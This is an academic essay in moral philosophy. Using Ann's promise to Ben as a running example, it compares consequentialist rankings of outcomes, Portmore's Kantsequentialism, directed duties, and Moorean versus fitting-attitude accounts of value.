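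Portmore's case for ranking outcomes seems to depend on conflating the two senses. He argues that whenever people act intentionally, they aim to make the world go a certain way, even if they aim only at doing the act itself, like someone who runs for the sake of running. He concludes that one ought to do whatever would make the world go as one ought to aim for it to go. The runner does bring it about that she runs, but it doesn't follow that the occurrence of a run is her reason for running. In a footnote, Portmore quotes Allen Wood's reading of Kant, on which the reason for an action is the reason for setting the end it serves. On that reading, if Ann aims to keep her promise because she owes it to Ben, her reason for going is that she owes it to Ben.

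A commenter raised a similar point when Portmore defended his view in *Deontology Is Compatible with Act-Consequentialism*, on the philosophy blog Daily Nous. People naturally say they donate "in order to" do good, the commenter noted, but that they collected a friend from the airport "because I promised". This wording matches Hurley's distinction, since the driver is responding to a fixed fact, the promise. Portmore replied that he did not clearly understand what it means for an act to "fit" a situation, and that a consequentialist could hold that an act is fitting when its outcome ranks highest.

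Hurley claims only to have shifted the burden of proof. The four views could all be true, but someone needs to argue for at least one of them without assuming the rest. In his best attempt, Portmore asks why Ann should keep her promise if the only end she ought to have is that as few promises as possible are broken. It is hard to see why. Portmore concludes that she needs a further end, but she might instead have a reason that doesn't come from an end at all.

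### Ann's own account

Emet found it self-centred for Ann to mind her own wrongs so much more than other people's. Christopher Howard (not the Howard who proposed the first-person ranking) makes the charge more sharply in *Consequentialists Must Kill* (2021). He calls this way of defending constraints "self-indulgent" because it appeals to a preference for keeping one's own hands clean. If Ann tells Ben that she would rather see two promises broken than break one herself, he may feel that she is treating him as a chance to stay innocent.

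Schuessler thinks that agent-relative value invites this complaint. The most familiar value that varies from person to person is one's own well-being, so giving extra weight to Ann's own breach looks like concern for Ann. He proposes that a kept promise has the same value for everyone, but that what each person is responsible for varies. In his example, your truthfulness is as valuable as mine, and I have reason to promote both, but I should not lie to stop you from lying.

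To explain this, Schuessler distinguishes attributability from accountability. An act or omission is *attributable* to someone if she could be held responsible for it under some scheme of moral accounting. Whether she is *accountable* for it depends on the particular scheme. If Ann keeps the taxi, her failure to help the strangers keep their promises is attributable to her. Under a consequentialist scheme, everybody shares one moral account, so the strangers' breaches count just as hers would. Under a deontological scheme, each person has a separate account, and Ann's doesn't include breaches that she could have prevented only by committing one herself. If each broken promise is a loss of 1, giving up the taxi still leads to the smaller loss in the shared account. In her own account, the loss is 0 if she keeps it and 1 if she gives it up.

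This produces the right verdict without the arbitrary 10, and Ann no longer has to think that her promise matters more than the strangers' promises. It works less well with a threshold, a number of other people's breaches that would justify Ann in letting Ben down. Most people agree with Ross that there is such a number, but Schuessler is concerned with strict constraints, and if other people's breaches never appear in Ann's account, no number of them could justify her.

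He recognizes that the charge of moral purity seems to apply to separate accounts too, since a person might care only about keeping hers clear. But he thinks accountability can be understood without putting the agent's purity first. For promises, the obvious way to do this is to ask *to whom* Ann is accountable. The strangers' friends have no complaint against her whether she comes or not, but Ben has one if she stays at home.

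### What Ben can do that nobody else can

Moral philosophers commonly sort acts into the obligatory, the permissible and the wrong. De Kenessey (2019) remarks in *Distinguishing Directed Obligation* that this leaves out directed duties. A ranking leaves them out too, because however finely it divides histories, it only gives each of Ann's options a position, which doesn't show whom she would wrong by choosing it.

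Michael Thompson's *What Is It to Wrong Someone?* (2004) distinguishes doing wrong from wronging someone. "Ann did wrong" is a statement about Ann, while "Ann wronged Ben" states a relation between two people. We can describe that relation either as Ann's duty to Ben or as Ben's right against Ann. Thompson calls this kind of relation *bipolar*.

Suppose Ann had privately vowed to help Ben instead of promising him, and that she takes vows as seriously as promises. Her ranking could give a broken vow the same weight of 10, and she would still take the taxi. But Ben could not release her from the vow, and she would not owe him an apology for breaking it. A single weight cannot represent these differences between a vow and a promise.

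The ranking can express some of them if it contains more detail. One can define "breach" so that Ann's staying at home after Ben has released her does not count, and rank a breach followed by an apology above a breach without one. Whoever writes these clauses must already know that Ben's word releases Ann and a neighbour's does not, and that an apology to the neighbour won't do. The single fact that Ben holds the claim explains all of this, but the ranking lists the same facts as separate stipulations that happen to mention the same man. *Directed Duties and Moral Repair* likewise looks to the special standing of the person owed the duty to find the practical difference that directedness makes.

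Darwall's *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006) describes another kind of reason that the ranking misses. In its example, a man is standing on your foot. You might get him to see that your pain is bad, which would give him a reason to move, but anyone else who could end the pain would have the same reason. Or you might demand that he get off, which would give him a reason that depends on your authority to make the demand. Schaab's *Kant and the Second Person* quotes Darwall's description of such reasons as resting on "authority and accountability relations between persons". Ben's reproach to Ann would appeal to a reason of this kind, because he would be holding her accountable and not just telling her that the world had gone badly.

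A consequentializer can fairly reply that a ranking is only meant to settle what Ann ought to do overall, not who holds a claim against her. *Why Obligations Can’t Be Bipolar (Directed) All the Way Down* partly supports this division. According to the paper, Ann would be to blame for breaking her promise without an excuse if keeping it is obligatory all things considered, but not merely because she owes it to Ben. If she has made two conflicting promises, owing something to each promisee doesn't settle which she should keep, so she has to weigh them. But if a ranking is used only for this weighing, it leaves out Ben's claim, which is what motivates Ann, unless that claim enters at some earlier stage.

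### Kantsequentialism

Portmore tries to derive the ranking from the respect that people owe one another. He calls his theory, which blends Kantian and consequentialist ideas, *Kantsequentialism*.

1. Persons, meaning beings who can use reason to set and pursue their own ends, have value in themselves. This value calls for respect towards the people who already exist. It doesn't call for producing as many people as possible.
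2. To respect people is, among other things, to be disposed not to interfere with their choices, to reason with them instead of manipulating them, and above all not to treat them as mere means.
3. Everyone therefore has a duty to adopt the end of not treating anyone as a mere means. This end generally has priority over others, including the end of minimizing such treatment by other people.
4. So an agent ought generally to prefer the prospect in which she refrains from treating someone that way. A prospect is the set of ways the world might go if she acts, with the probability of each.
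5. An act is permissible if and only if there is no alternative whose prospect she ought to prefer.

On Portmore's definition, you treat someone as a means if you behave towards him in some way for the sake of an end, intending his presence or participation to contribute to it. You treat him as a *mere* means if he also hasn't given free and informed consent and could reasonably refuse to. Giving Juan a severe headache against his will treats him as a mere means if it is done to spare several others a mild one, but not if it is done to save their lives, because he couldn't reasonably refuse when they have so much more at stake. Portmore also limits the priority in the third step. He holds that one may commit a murder if it is the only way to prevent hundreds of murders by others or dozens of one's own. He therefore rejects Kant's claim that persons have a worth that nobody may ever trade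 against anything else.

Portmore considers the theory consequentialist because the rank of an act's outcome still makes the act right. He distinguishes what makes an act right from what ultimately explains why it is right. The eighteenth-century theologian William Paley held that acts are right because God wills them, and that God wills us to maximize happiness because God is good. God's goodness is then the ultimate explanation, but in Paley's theory God's will still makes acts right. Similarly, the rank of the outcome can make it right to respect someone even though that person's value explains the rank.

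This largely answers the complaint that the ranking only records verdicts, because the ranking now follows from a claim about persons that one could accept or reject before considering any particular case. But then respect explains the verdicts, and the ranking is an intermediate step. Portmore argues that the step is necessary. He says that treating someone as a mere means can't be what fundamentally makes an act wrong, because the same treatment would be permissible if it prevented millions of murders, so we need a comparison with the agent's other ends. We do need a comparison, but Ross compares duties without ranking outcomes. A reader of Portmore's blog post also worried that the same method could turn a form of rule consequentialism into act consequentialism, if we ought to prefer the worlds in which we follow the best rules. Portmore told another reader that he cared less about the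 labels than about combining the two ideas in one theory.

Kantsequentialism also rejects one part of Hurley's circle, since it holds that persons, and not only states of affairs, have value at the most basic level. But it keeps the circle's view of reasons, so respect for Ben gives Ann a reason to go only by determining which prospect she ought to prefer. Yet if respect can directly require her to have a preference, it is unclear why it could not directly require her to act. Portmore's answer depends on his view that every intentional action aims at making the world go a certain way, which Hurley disputes.

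On moral purity, Portmore has a convincing case about killing, adapted from Emet. You have given Valentino 2 cubic centimetres of a slow poison, twice the lethal dose. Yasmin has given 1 to Vladimir and 1 to Vasily. You now receive 2 cubic centimetres of antidote, which can save either Valentino or the other two. Someone who mainly wanted to avoid becoming a murderer would save Valentino. Kantsequentialism permits you to save the other two, because you have already treated Valentino as a mere means and no antidote can change that. The theory concerns how you treat people now, and it need not make you care about your moral record.

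Promises are harder for the theory to explain. If Ann gives the taxi to the strangers, she lets Ben down, but his presence and participation contribute nothing to her plan, so by Portmore's definition she does not treat him as a means. (A borrower who promises a repayment he never intends to make does treat the lender as a means.) Portmore therefore relies on a separate end, minimizing one's own broken promises, and supports it with a case from a 2009 paper by Lopez and colleagues. Joe has promised to help Mark, Bill and Frank move house in the same week, and can help either Mark or the other two. It seems that he should break his promise to Mark. But if breaking it would instead allow David to keep his own promises to Bill and Frank, it seems that Joe should help Mark. Portmore infers that the reason lies with the agent, who has a special responsibility for his own promises.

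Under that inference, Ben is still one entry in Ann's total, as he was under the simplest ranking. We also don't have to accept it, because claims explain Joe's case at least as well. In the first version, all three men have a claim on Joe, and he can satisfy two of those claims. In the second, only Mark has a claim on Joe, since Bill and Frank have theirs on David. Claims also explain the taxi case, where the friends of the two strangers have claims on those strangers and Ben has one on Ann.

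Portmore could accept this explanation. He has since widened the end of respect to cover any failure to show respect for a person, and added an end of partiality within certain special relationships. The relation between a promiser and a promisee might well be one of these. Ann ought then to prefer the prospect in which she goes to Ben because she promised *him*. Portmore would say that the promise gives her a reason to go by giving her that preference, whereas Hurley would say that the reason doesn't depend on the preference. The taxi case can't decide between them, since both explanations start from the promise to Ben and conclude that Ann should take the taxi.

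## Does value lie first in good states or in what merits a response?

The disagreement between Portmore and Hurley depends partly on what value is. On a *good-state account*, value belongs first to states of affairs, and reasons for action are reasons to bring about good ones. On a *fitting-attitude account*, to be valuable is to merit a favourable attitude, such as respect, love or desire. People and things, as well as states of affairs, can merit these attitudes.

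A state of affairs is anything that is or could be the case, such as Ben being relieved on Saturday night. It can include the past, as in "Ann did what she had promised", so a whole history counts as one large state of affairs. Defenders of good-state accounts can therefore treat kept promises as good.

### Moore's good states

G. E. Moore gave the classic good-state account in *Principia Ethica* (1903). Its central idea is *intrinsic value*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) introduces by asking why something is good until the answers run out. It is good that Ann helps Ben because his furniture needs moving, and it is good that the furniture gets moved because he will be relieved. His relief may be good for no further reason. Whatever ends the series has intrinsic value, and the earlier items are good only because of their connection with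 it.

To find out what has intrinsic value, Moore recommends imagining that a thing exists by itself and asking whether its existence would be good. He uses this test against the view that only pleasure is good. He finds it absurd that, on this view, a world containing nothing but pleasure would be better than one with slightly less pleasure but also knowledge, love, beauty and moral qualities. He also argues that goodness cannot be defined. If "good" meant "what we desire to desire", for example, it would make no sense to ask whether what we desire to desire is good, but the question does make sense. Philosophers still disagree about whether this argument works.

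Moore attributed intrinsic value to many kinds of thing, including books. Tucker (2017), in *The Concept of Intrinsic Goodness*, defends a stricter version of this view, on which only finely specified items such as states of affairs have intrinsic value. A state's intrinsic value depends only on what the state contains, and the state would keep that value in isolation. Ross held a similar view about facts. Christine Korsgaard suggested that a gorgeously enamelled frying pan might be good for its own sake. On Ross's view, the intrinsic value would lie in the fact that the pan plays a certain part in someone's life, and the pan would have only extrinsic value. His view would likewise treat Ben's importance as the value of facts about him, such as his being happy.

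The value of a state also depends on how its parts fit together. Moore's principle of *organic unities* is that a whole may be worth more or less than the sum of its parts. In *The Ideal*, the final chapter of his book, he applies it to the enjoyment of beauty. The emotion alone has little value and an unseen beautiful object has hardly any, but responding to the object's beauty with the right emotion is one of the best things there are. The same emotion directed at something ugly can make a bad whole. Ross's example is closer to fairness. He says it is better that a good person be happy and a bad person unhappy than the reverse, although both situations contain the same virtue, vice, happiness and unhappiness.

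Other Mooreans prefer to add up values, but they must avoid counting the same good twice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a whole containing three independent goods worth 10, 20 and 30, which should be worth 60 in total. But its parts also include the three pairs of goods, worth 30, 40 and 50, and counting these too would raise the total to 180. Michael Zimmerman's solution is, roughly, to count only states that have no valuable states among their parts. Anyone who adds up the value of Ann's Saturday faces the same problem, because her keeping her promise may be a further good or may just be the help Ben received under another description. If Moore is right about organic unities, the promise and the help might also form a whole with a value that neither has alone.

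Personal affection is another of the greatest goods on Moore's list, and he thinks it is better when what people believe about each other is true. He imagines someone who enjoys beautiful scenery and admirable company for all eternity, although none of it exists. He judges that universe greatly inferior to one in which both are real. By that standard, the valuable state in Ann and Ben's friendship includes Ben as well as the feeling in Ann's mind.

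### From good states to duties

Moore argues in *Ethics in Relation to Conduct*, an earlier chapter of the same book, that our duty is always to produce the most good. He claims that to call an act an absolute duty is to say that doing it is unique in value. The act can't be the only valuable thing in the world or the most valuable, because there are many dutiful acts and they can't each be the only one or the best. Moore concludes that a dutiful act is unique only in that the world will be better if we do it than if we do anything else. He says the maxim that we should do justice though the heavens fall therefore holds only if the universe gains more from the justice than it loses by the falling of the heavens.

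Moore's opening claim is the weak point. If Ann has a duty to help Ben because she owes it to him, helping him need not be unique in value. Ross agreed with Moore that some things are intrinsically good and that we have a duty to produce them, but he thought we have other duties too. Chappell argues in *Fittingness* that even consequentialists should not define rightness in terms of goodness. One can therefore accept Moore's view of value and reject his view of duty.

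If only states of affairs have value, promoting good states does seem the natural response. We can bring about a good state, preserve it or be glad of it, but we can't make it a promise, ask its permission or apologize to it. If other people's importance consists entirely in the value of states involving them, it is hard to see what Ann could owe Ben apart from helping to bring about good states.

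### What merits a response

Fitting-attitude accounts hold that something is valuable if and only if it is fitting to value it. "Fitting" means that the thing merits the attitude, as an admirable person merits admiration. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* explains that these accounts add that the thing is valuable *because* it is fitting to value it. A follower of Moore can accept the equivalence but say that valuing the thing is fitting because the thing is valuable. Hurka therefore considers the two views less different than they seem, since both sides usually agree that the good is what it is correct to love and disagree only about which claim is more fundamental.

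PhilPapers' *Buck Passing Accounts of Moral Value* compares several formulations of the idea. Franz Brentano, writing in the late nineteenth century, held that something is good if it is correct to love it. A. C. Ewing, a twentieth-century British philosopher, held that something is good if it is a fitting object of a favourable attitude. Rabinowicz (2013), in *Value*, adds that the reason for favouring an object determines the kind of value it has. An object has final value if it is fitting to favour it for its own sake, and instrumental value if it is fitting to favour it for its effects.

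Brand Blanshard objected that these accounts reverse the order of explanation. He would say that it is fitting to value Ben's relief because the relief is good. Ewing replied that it is fitting because of whatever makes the relief good, such as Ben no longer having to worry. That feature makes the relief both good and fitting to value.

Scanlon developed this reply into the *buck-passing* account, named for passing the job of giving reasons from a thing's value to its other properties. On his view, to call something valuable is to say that it has other properties that give people reasons to respond to it in certain ways. If Ann's friendship with Ben is valuable because it makes them happy, their happiness gives her a reason to look after it, and its being valuable gives her no additional reason. Some fitting-attitude theorists allow that value provides a reason, but one that adds no weight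 to the reasons it comes from. On either view, giving the friendship five points for the happiness and five more for being valuable would count the same reason twice.

Scanlon doesn't specify a single response that every valuable thing merits. The reasons we have to respond to a valuable piece of music differ from our reasons to respond to a valuable friendship, and understanding something's value often involves knowing *how* to value it. Other writers include respecting, protecting, taking pleasure in something and being glad that it is so. Deonna and Teroni, in *Which Attitudes for the Fitting Attitude Analysis of Value?*, point out that the attitudes must not depend on the value concepts that they are supposed to explain. If admiring someone just meant judging her to be admirable, we could not use admiration to explain what "admirable" means. (Critics also object that a threat can give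 someone a reason to value a worthless thing, a problem that Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen discuss in *The Strike of the Demon* (2004).)

An attitude can also be fitting for some people and not others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts awe, which anyone should feel toward something awesome, with shame, which a shameful act merits only from the person who did it and perhaps from people close to her. These accounts can therefore allow that the same event merits different responses from different people, without treating the event as better or worse relative to each of them.

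### Promoting and honouring

In his 1991 essay *Consequentialism*, Philip Pettit distinguished between promoting a value and honouring it. To promote a value is to do whatever leads to the most of it, whoever realizes it. To honour a value is to act in accordance with it oneself, even if less of it results overall. If the value is fidelity to one's word, Ann promotes it by giving up the taxi, since two promises are then kept instead of one. She honours it by taking the taxi. In *Direct Consequentialism Unlimited*, Pettit describes consequentialists as thinking that an option is right because it promotes value or the good overall. They approve of honouring a value only when that is the best way to promote it.

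Philosophers can agree about the nature of value but disagree about promoting it, as Ross and Moore did. A fitting-attitude theorist can also believe in promoting value. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005), Moore's consequentialism echoed Brentano's, even though Brentano explained goodness in terms of correct love. If the only fitting attitude were to desire that some state obtain, a fitting-attitude account would also produce a ranking of states. Portmore relies on this when he ranks outcomes by what Ann has most reason to prefer.

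Jonathan Dancy thought that buck-passing, the view that being valuable just is having properties that give people reasons, might settle the argument in favour of consequentialism. A follower of Ross wants to say that Ann's promise gives her a reason to help Ben that does not come from the value of helping him. But if buck-passing is right, helping Ben seems to be valuable whenever there is a reason to do it. Olson, in *Buck-Passing and the Consequentialism/Deontology Distinction*, considers Dancy's objection well founded, though not in exactly the way Dancy meant. Even so, calling an act valuable in the buck-passing sense doesn't imply that we should maximize the number of such acts. If Ann has a reason to keep her promise, keeping it is valuable, but the right response to that value may be to keep the promise rather than to increase the number of promises kept.

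Fitting-attitude accounts do remove one obstacle to honouring. If a person or an object can merit a response, we need not assume that every response aims at bringing something about. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson gives the example of an ugly bracelet from a friend. It makes sense to cherish the bracelet because of who gave it, and to stop if the friend becomes an enemy, although the bracelet has not changed. Cherishing it involves looking after it and being sorry to lose it, but doesn't give the owner a reason to want more bracelets in the world, or to throw this one away so that two other people can keep theirs.

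Pettit's term "honouring" doesn't yet describe what Ann owes to Ben. If she honours fidelity by keeping her promise, she is responding to a value, and she could honour it just as well by keeping a private vow. Respect for Ben is a response to Ben himself.

In *The Robust Demands of the Good* (2015), Pettit tried to bring such responses into consequentialism. Andrić (2019), in *Consequentialism and Robust Goods*, explains that the theory counts attachment, virtue and respect as what Pettit calls "rich" goods. To give someone a rich good, one must treat her well and be disposed to do so even if circumstances were different. If Ann came to help Ben only because she had nothing better to do, he would get the help but not the good of having a faithful friend. Pettit (2023), in *A Morality Fit for Humans*, argues that consequentialism conflicts with ordinary moral psychology only if it is combined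 with a utilitarian or similar theory of value.

This brings the ranking's description of good states closer to Ann's motives, since a good state now includes her disposition as well as the help. But if everyone is still meant to promote these goods, the taxi case can arise again, with faithful relationships in place of kept promises. Pettit would then have to let the ranking vary with the agent or argue that betraying one friend to secure other people's faithfulness always loses more value than it gains.

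### Persons before states

Anderson argues in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993) that consequentialists start from the wrong kind of thing. Piper's *Making Sense of Value* (1996) examines the theory of value behind the argument, which runs roughly as follows.

1. Something is valuable if it makes sense for someone to value it.
2. To value something intrinsically is to have a set of favourable attitudes towards it, such as love, awe or concern. Each way of valuing has its own standards for what one notices, feels, wants and does. Parents who were proud of their children's achievements but indifferent to their being in danger would not love them.
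3. People and things are the immediate objects of these attitudes. We respect and love persons, feel affection for pets and contemplate beautiful paintings with admiration.
4. It makes sense to value most states of affairs only because it makes sense to care about the people, animals, communities and things in them.
5. States of affairs therefore have only extrinsic value, which depends on the value of what they contain.
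6. Consequentialists treat states of affairs as the only things with intrinsic value, and tell us to maximize that value.
7. They are therefore telling us to maximize something whose value comes from elsewhere, which Anderson considers incoherent.

Ann's case makes the fourth step plausible. It matters which flat the wardrobe is in because Ben matters and he wants it in a particular one. The location has no importance in itself. Someone who cared where the wardrobe was but didn't care about Ben would have misunderstood why it was worth moving.

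Anderson holds that a person values something only if her conduct expresses her attitude in a way that others could recognize from shared social norms. Piper thinks this requirement is too demanding. She describes a television advertisement in which a man takes a woman to an expensive restaurant and gives her a small jewel box containing a pin shaped like a clown's face. He has probably expressed his affection badly, but it doesn't follow that he has none. Anderson also says that people whose society has no norms for expressing their considered attitudes should invent some, which suggests that they can have the attitudes first.

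The argument about states of affairs doesn't need the disputed requirement. Piper's criticism still shows a difference between respecting Ben and promising him something. Ann can respect Ben without his ever knowing it, but she can't make him a promise without communicating it. Piper remarks that honouring a person, in the sense of applauding her or treating her with deference, is more like promising than like admiring, because it depends on public acts.

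The fifth step is less secure than the fourth, because calling something's value "extrinsic" can mean either that the value doesn't come from the thing's internal properties or that the thing isn't valuable as an end. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999) discuss this difference in *A Distinction in Value*. Shelly Kagan's example is the pen with which Abraham Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation. Its value depends on its history, but it may still be worth valuing for its own sake. Similarly, Ben's safety may matter only because Ben matters, and yet be worth wanting as an end. Tucker denies that such examples separate the two kinds of value. But if they do, Anderson can't conclude that states have merely derivative value just because their value depends on persons.

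Robert Card replies to Anderson by distinguishing two forms of teleology, the kind of theory that directs action towards ends. The first form allows things other than states of affairs to have intrinsic value. Consequentialists who accept it can agree with Anderson that persons have such value and still rank outcomes when deciding what to do, so her claim doesn't undermine their view. Kantsequentialism has this structure. The second form holds that only states of affairs have intrinsic value. Card argues that Anderson's reasoning doesn't necessarily defeat this form either. A Moorean could say, for example, that caring about Ben draws our attention to certain good states without showing that Ben has a further value of his own.

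Card's first point answers the charge of incoherence. A bus company can sensibly try to minimize delays even though delays matter only because passengers do. Similarly, one can maximize the goodness of states while believing that this goodness comes from the people in them. But the bus company would need another argument to show that minimizing total delay is the right way to treat its passengers, since it might reduce the total by abandoning the few who live on a remote route. If persons are the source of value, consequentialists likewise need to show that maximizing is the right response to them.

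The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Anderson and Moore are asking different questions. It takes Anderson, like Kant, to be concerned with how we ought to behave towards persons, whereas Moore asks how good it is that certain things are the case. When Kant says that rational beings have a worth "above all price", he can't mean that they have infinite intrinsic value in Moore's sense, because then any world with people in it would be as good as a world could be. Anderson and Moore could both be right, but then an answer to Moore's question would not settle how Ann should treat Ben.

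### When Ann stays at home

Suppose Ann breaks her promise to Ben because she would rather watch television. A Moorean can list what is lost: Ben's relief, his trust in her, some of the affection between them, and perhaps the whole that the promise and its fulfilment would have formed. On this view, Ann's fault is that she left the world worse than she could have made it. This explains why breaking an important promise is usually worse than breaking a trivial one, but not why Ben in particular has a complaint. He has lost more than anyone else, but any well-informed stranger could equally point out that Ann failed to produce the most good.

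For Anderson, Ann failed to respond properly to Ben himself. He merits respect, and she treated his claim on her as something she could ignore when it was inconvenient. Her breach calls for different responses from different people. It is fitting for Ann to feel guilty and for Ben to resent what she did. A neighbour who hears about it may disapprove, but has nothing to feel guilty about and no injury to forgive. This also helps with Emet's charge of self-centredness. Guilt differs in kind from the neighbour's disapproval, so Ann can think her breach and a stranger's are equally bad and still be the only one who should feel guilty about hers.

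However, respect alone doesn't explain why Ann should take the taxi. Ben merited respect before she promised him anything, and the two friends waiting for the strangers merit it too. Ben's position differs from theirs because Ann made him a promise. Anderson can accept this, since she holds that what it makes sense to do now depends on what one has done in the past. A fitting-attitude account can therefore accommodate Ben's claim, but we still need an explanation of how a promise changes what respect requires. One such explanation is Owens and Shiffrin's view that a promise transfers authority to the promisee.

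### A fair share of respect

The patients who need the same kidney have equal claims from the start, so this difficulty doesn't arise. If the doctor gives the kidney to Carl because she likes his face, she has failed to treat Dina as someone whose claim counts as much as his. We can state Dina's complaint without deciding how much worse the doctor has made the world. Broome's theory implied that throwing the kidney away would be perfectly fair, though terrible in another respect. In terms of fitting attitudes, a doctor who threw it away would have failed to respond properly to either patient, and both could complain about how she treated them.

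A Moorean would look for the unfairness in the value of a whole. Ross thought it better for happiness to go to the good person. Similarly, one could hold that an outcome is better if both patients had an equal chance, even if neither patient's life is better for it. Unlike Broome's version, this view conflicts with the Pareto principle. The correct response to this value would still be to promote it, so the nurse should skip her own fair lottery if that would secure two others.

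Respect gives less guidance when the doctor must choose between saving five people and saving one. All six merit equal respect, and this alone doesn't tell her whether to toss a coin or save the five. If she ranks outcomes, she can compare the four extra lives with the unfairness to the sixth person, as Broome did. If she starts from what people merit, she can add that they also merit benevolence, which gives her a reason to save more of them, but she must then weigh benevolence against respect. Anderson thinks it makes no sense to maximize the value of goods that have no common measure, so if benevolence and respect have none, the doctor will have to weigh them without adding up their values.

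## Which objections tell between the two accounts of value?

A fitting-attitude account can accommodate Ben's complaint, because a person can merit a response in a way that a total cannot. This counts in the account's favour only if it also works for value in general. Critics have mostly tested it on cases that don't involve promises, and some of those cases matter more to the theory of value than to Ann and Ben's situation. Defenders of good-state accounts, by contrast, must explain why something that is simply good, and not good from anyone's particular standpoint, should give Ann a reason that the two strangers don't share.

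### Admiring a demon

Suppose a demon will torture you unless you admire him. You have an excellent reason to admire him, but he isn't admirable. If being valuable is just having properties that give people reasons for a favourable attitude, his threat seems to make him valuable. Philosophers call this the *wrong kind of reason* problem. In Roger Crisp's version, discussed in *The Strike of the Demon*, the demon insists that you prefer a saucer of mud.

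The problem also arises without demons. Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson describe a rich, generous and touchy friend who will give you less if he suspects that you envy his possessions. This gives you a good reason not to envy them, but it doesn't make them any less enviable. A hedonist may find that people get more pleasure if they value knowledge and freedom for their own sake. He then has a reason to value them that way, even though by his own theory they have no value in themselves. Parents may have a duty to cherish their children, however unworthy they are.

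Norcross's defence of John, who promised to return the statue, has the same structure. The benefits of John's attachment to his promises give him a reason to have it, but they don't show that the promise to his grandfather merits that attachment. A fitting-attitude theorist who can't separate these two kinds of reason also can't distinguish Ben's meriting respect from the usefulness of respecting him.

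Derek Parfit distinguished reasons given by facts about an attitude's object from reasons given by facts about having the attitude. That admiring the demon would spare you torture seems to be a fact about your admiration, not about the demon. But Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen think the distinction helps little, because one can convert any fact about an attitude into a fact about its object. If admiring the demon would save you, then he has the property of being someone you would save yourself by admiring.

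Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen prefer to require that a reason both justify the attitude and be what the person favours the object *for*. A firefighter's courage justifies admiring her, and it is what people admire in her. A demon's threat to punish anyone who doesn't admire him justifies admiring him, but you would have to admire him for something else. The requirement works in most cases, but they concede that it seems to fail in some, such as when the demon demands admiration precisely for his determination to punish anyone who withholds it. They see a way around such cases, but it makes the analysis less general, and they end unsure whether the problem has a solution.

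Some philosophers reply that the threat gives you no reason to admire the demon, only a reason to want to admire him or to try to make yourself do so. Conor McHugh and Jonathan Way allow that the threat may be a reason to admire him but deny that it makes admiration fitting. On their view, "fitting" does not mean "supported by reasons", so an account of value in terms of fit does not imply that the demon is valuable. This solves the problem if we can understand "fitting" without defining it in terms of reasons.

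### Stones and mud

Critics have long suspected that any such definition is circular. As Ross pointed out in 1939, it would be circular if admiring something already involved thinking it good. Ewing replied, much as he did to Blanshard, that we admire the firefighter for her courage, not her goodness.

Bykvist (2009) complains in *No good fit* that philosophers have paid much less attention to finding the right attitudes than to the wrong kind of reason problem. Ewing's list of "pro attitudes" included choice, desire, liking, pursuit, approval and admiration. It is hard to say what makes all of these favourable without calling them the attitudes that good things merit. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen suggest that one might treat the account as a recipe instead of a single definition, analysing the admirable in terms of admiration, the desirable in terms of desire, and the trustworthy in terms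 of trust. That is enough for Ben's case, which requires an account of respect and not of favourable attitudes in general.

The word "fitting" may also make the definition circular. If it means that the attitude is good to have, the definition again explains value in terms of value. Ewing avoided this by treating fittingness as a basic kind of "ought", different from moral obligation. For example, it is fitting to like pleasure, but hardly a moral duty. McHugh and Way also take fittingness as basic, as does Christopher Howard.

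Wittgenstein remarked in 1949 that if you fit three solid stones together into a ball, you learn something about their shapes, but that Ewing's definition had only three lumps of mud, which anyone can press into a ball. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen reply that it is informative to learn how "good", "right" and "admire" constrain one another, even if all three are vague. That seems fair, although it won't persuade anyone who is unsure which responses are fitting. But Moore is in no better position, since he said that nobody could define "good". Each account leaves one notion undefined, so circularity gives little reason to prefer either.

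In *The explanatory objection to the fitting attitude analysis of value*, Orsi and Garcia (2021) object that fittingness and value have different explanations. Whether admiration fits the firefighter depends partly on what she is like and partly on what admiration is, since her courage doesn't make it fitting to find her funny. They argue that her value is explained differently. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (2021) respond in *Explaining value*, and their earlier paper already suggested an answer. Once we specify that the attitude is admiration, the firefighter's own properties are enough to explain why it is fitting.

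### One's own child

A father sees two children in danger, his own and a stranger's, and only one can survive. It is fitting for him to prefer that his own child live. But that outcome isn't better than the other, because the stranger's child matters just as much. That child also has a father, and it is fitting for him to prefer the opposite outcome. So if "better" means "fitting to prefer", each outcome is better than the other.

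Unlike the demon's threat, the father's love is not a reason of the wrong kind. He is responding to the boy himself, not trying to secure some benefit by loving him. So a solution to the demon's case may not help here.

A theorist might say that one outcome is better than another only if it is fitting for *everyone* to prefer it. That gives the right answer for the two children, since the fathers fittingly prefer different outcomes and neither outcome is better. Suppose instead that two other children would survive if one father's child died. Most people would call this the better outcome, but it may still be fitting for him to prefer that his own child live. If so, it isn't fitting for everyone to prefer the survival of the two, and by this definition their survival isn't better.

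The definition has to specify whose attitudes count, and for how much. In *The Subtleties of Fit*, Achs and Na'aman reassess the general principle behind such definitions, that a joke is amusing if and only if it is fitting to be amused by it, an act regrettable if and only if it is fitting to regret it, and so on. Whether a response is fitting often depends on one's relation to the object. It is fitting for a swimmer and her coach to be proud of her record, but it would be odd for a spectator who had never met her to be proud of it. Partiality is therefore a problem for a definition of "better" that ignores such relations, including Ann's promise to Ben, but not for the idea of fit.

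### Happy egrets

Bykvist also asks about *solitary goods*, states that contain nobody who could favour anything. Suppose a world has happy egrets but no person ever exists in it. The egrets' happiness seems good. But nobody can be pleased that such a world exists, because being pleased about something involves believing it, and this belief would be false if anyone held it. If value requires a fitting favourable attitude, it is hard to see which attitude that could be.

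*Fitting Attitudes and Solitary Goods* (2013) answers that although nobody inside the egrets' world can favour it, people in ours can do so by contemplating it. They can imagine that world without believing in it, much as a reader can be glad for a character in a novel. The paper also addresses what Bykvist calls the distance problem. How strongly it is fitting to favour something may depend on how close one is to it, but its value doesn't, and everyone is a long way from the egrets. It proposes a veil of ignorance, which roughly means asking how strongly someone would fittingly favour a state if she did not know her own position in relation to it.

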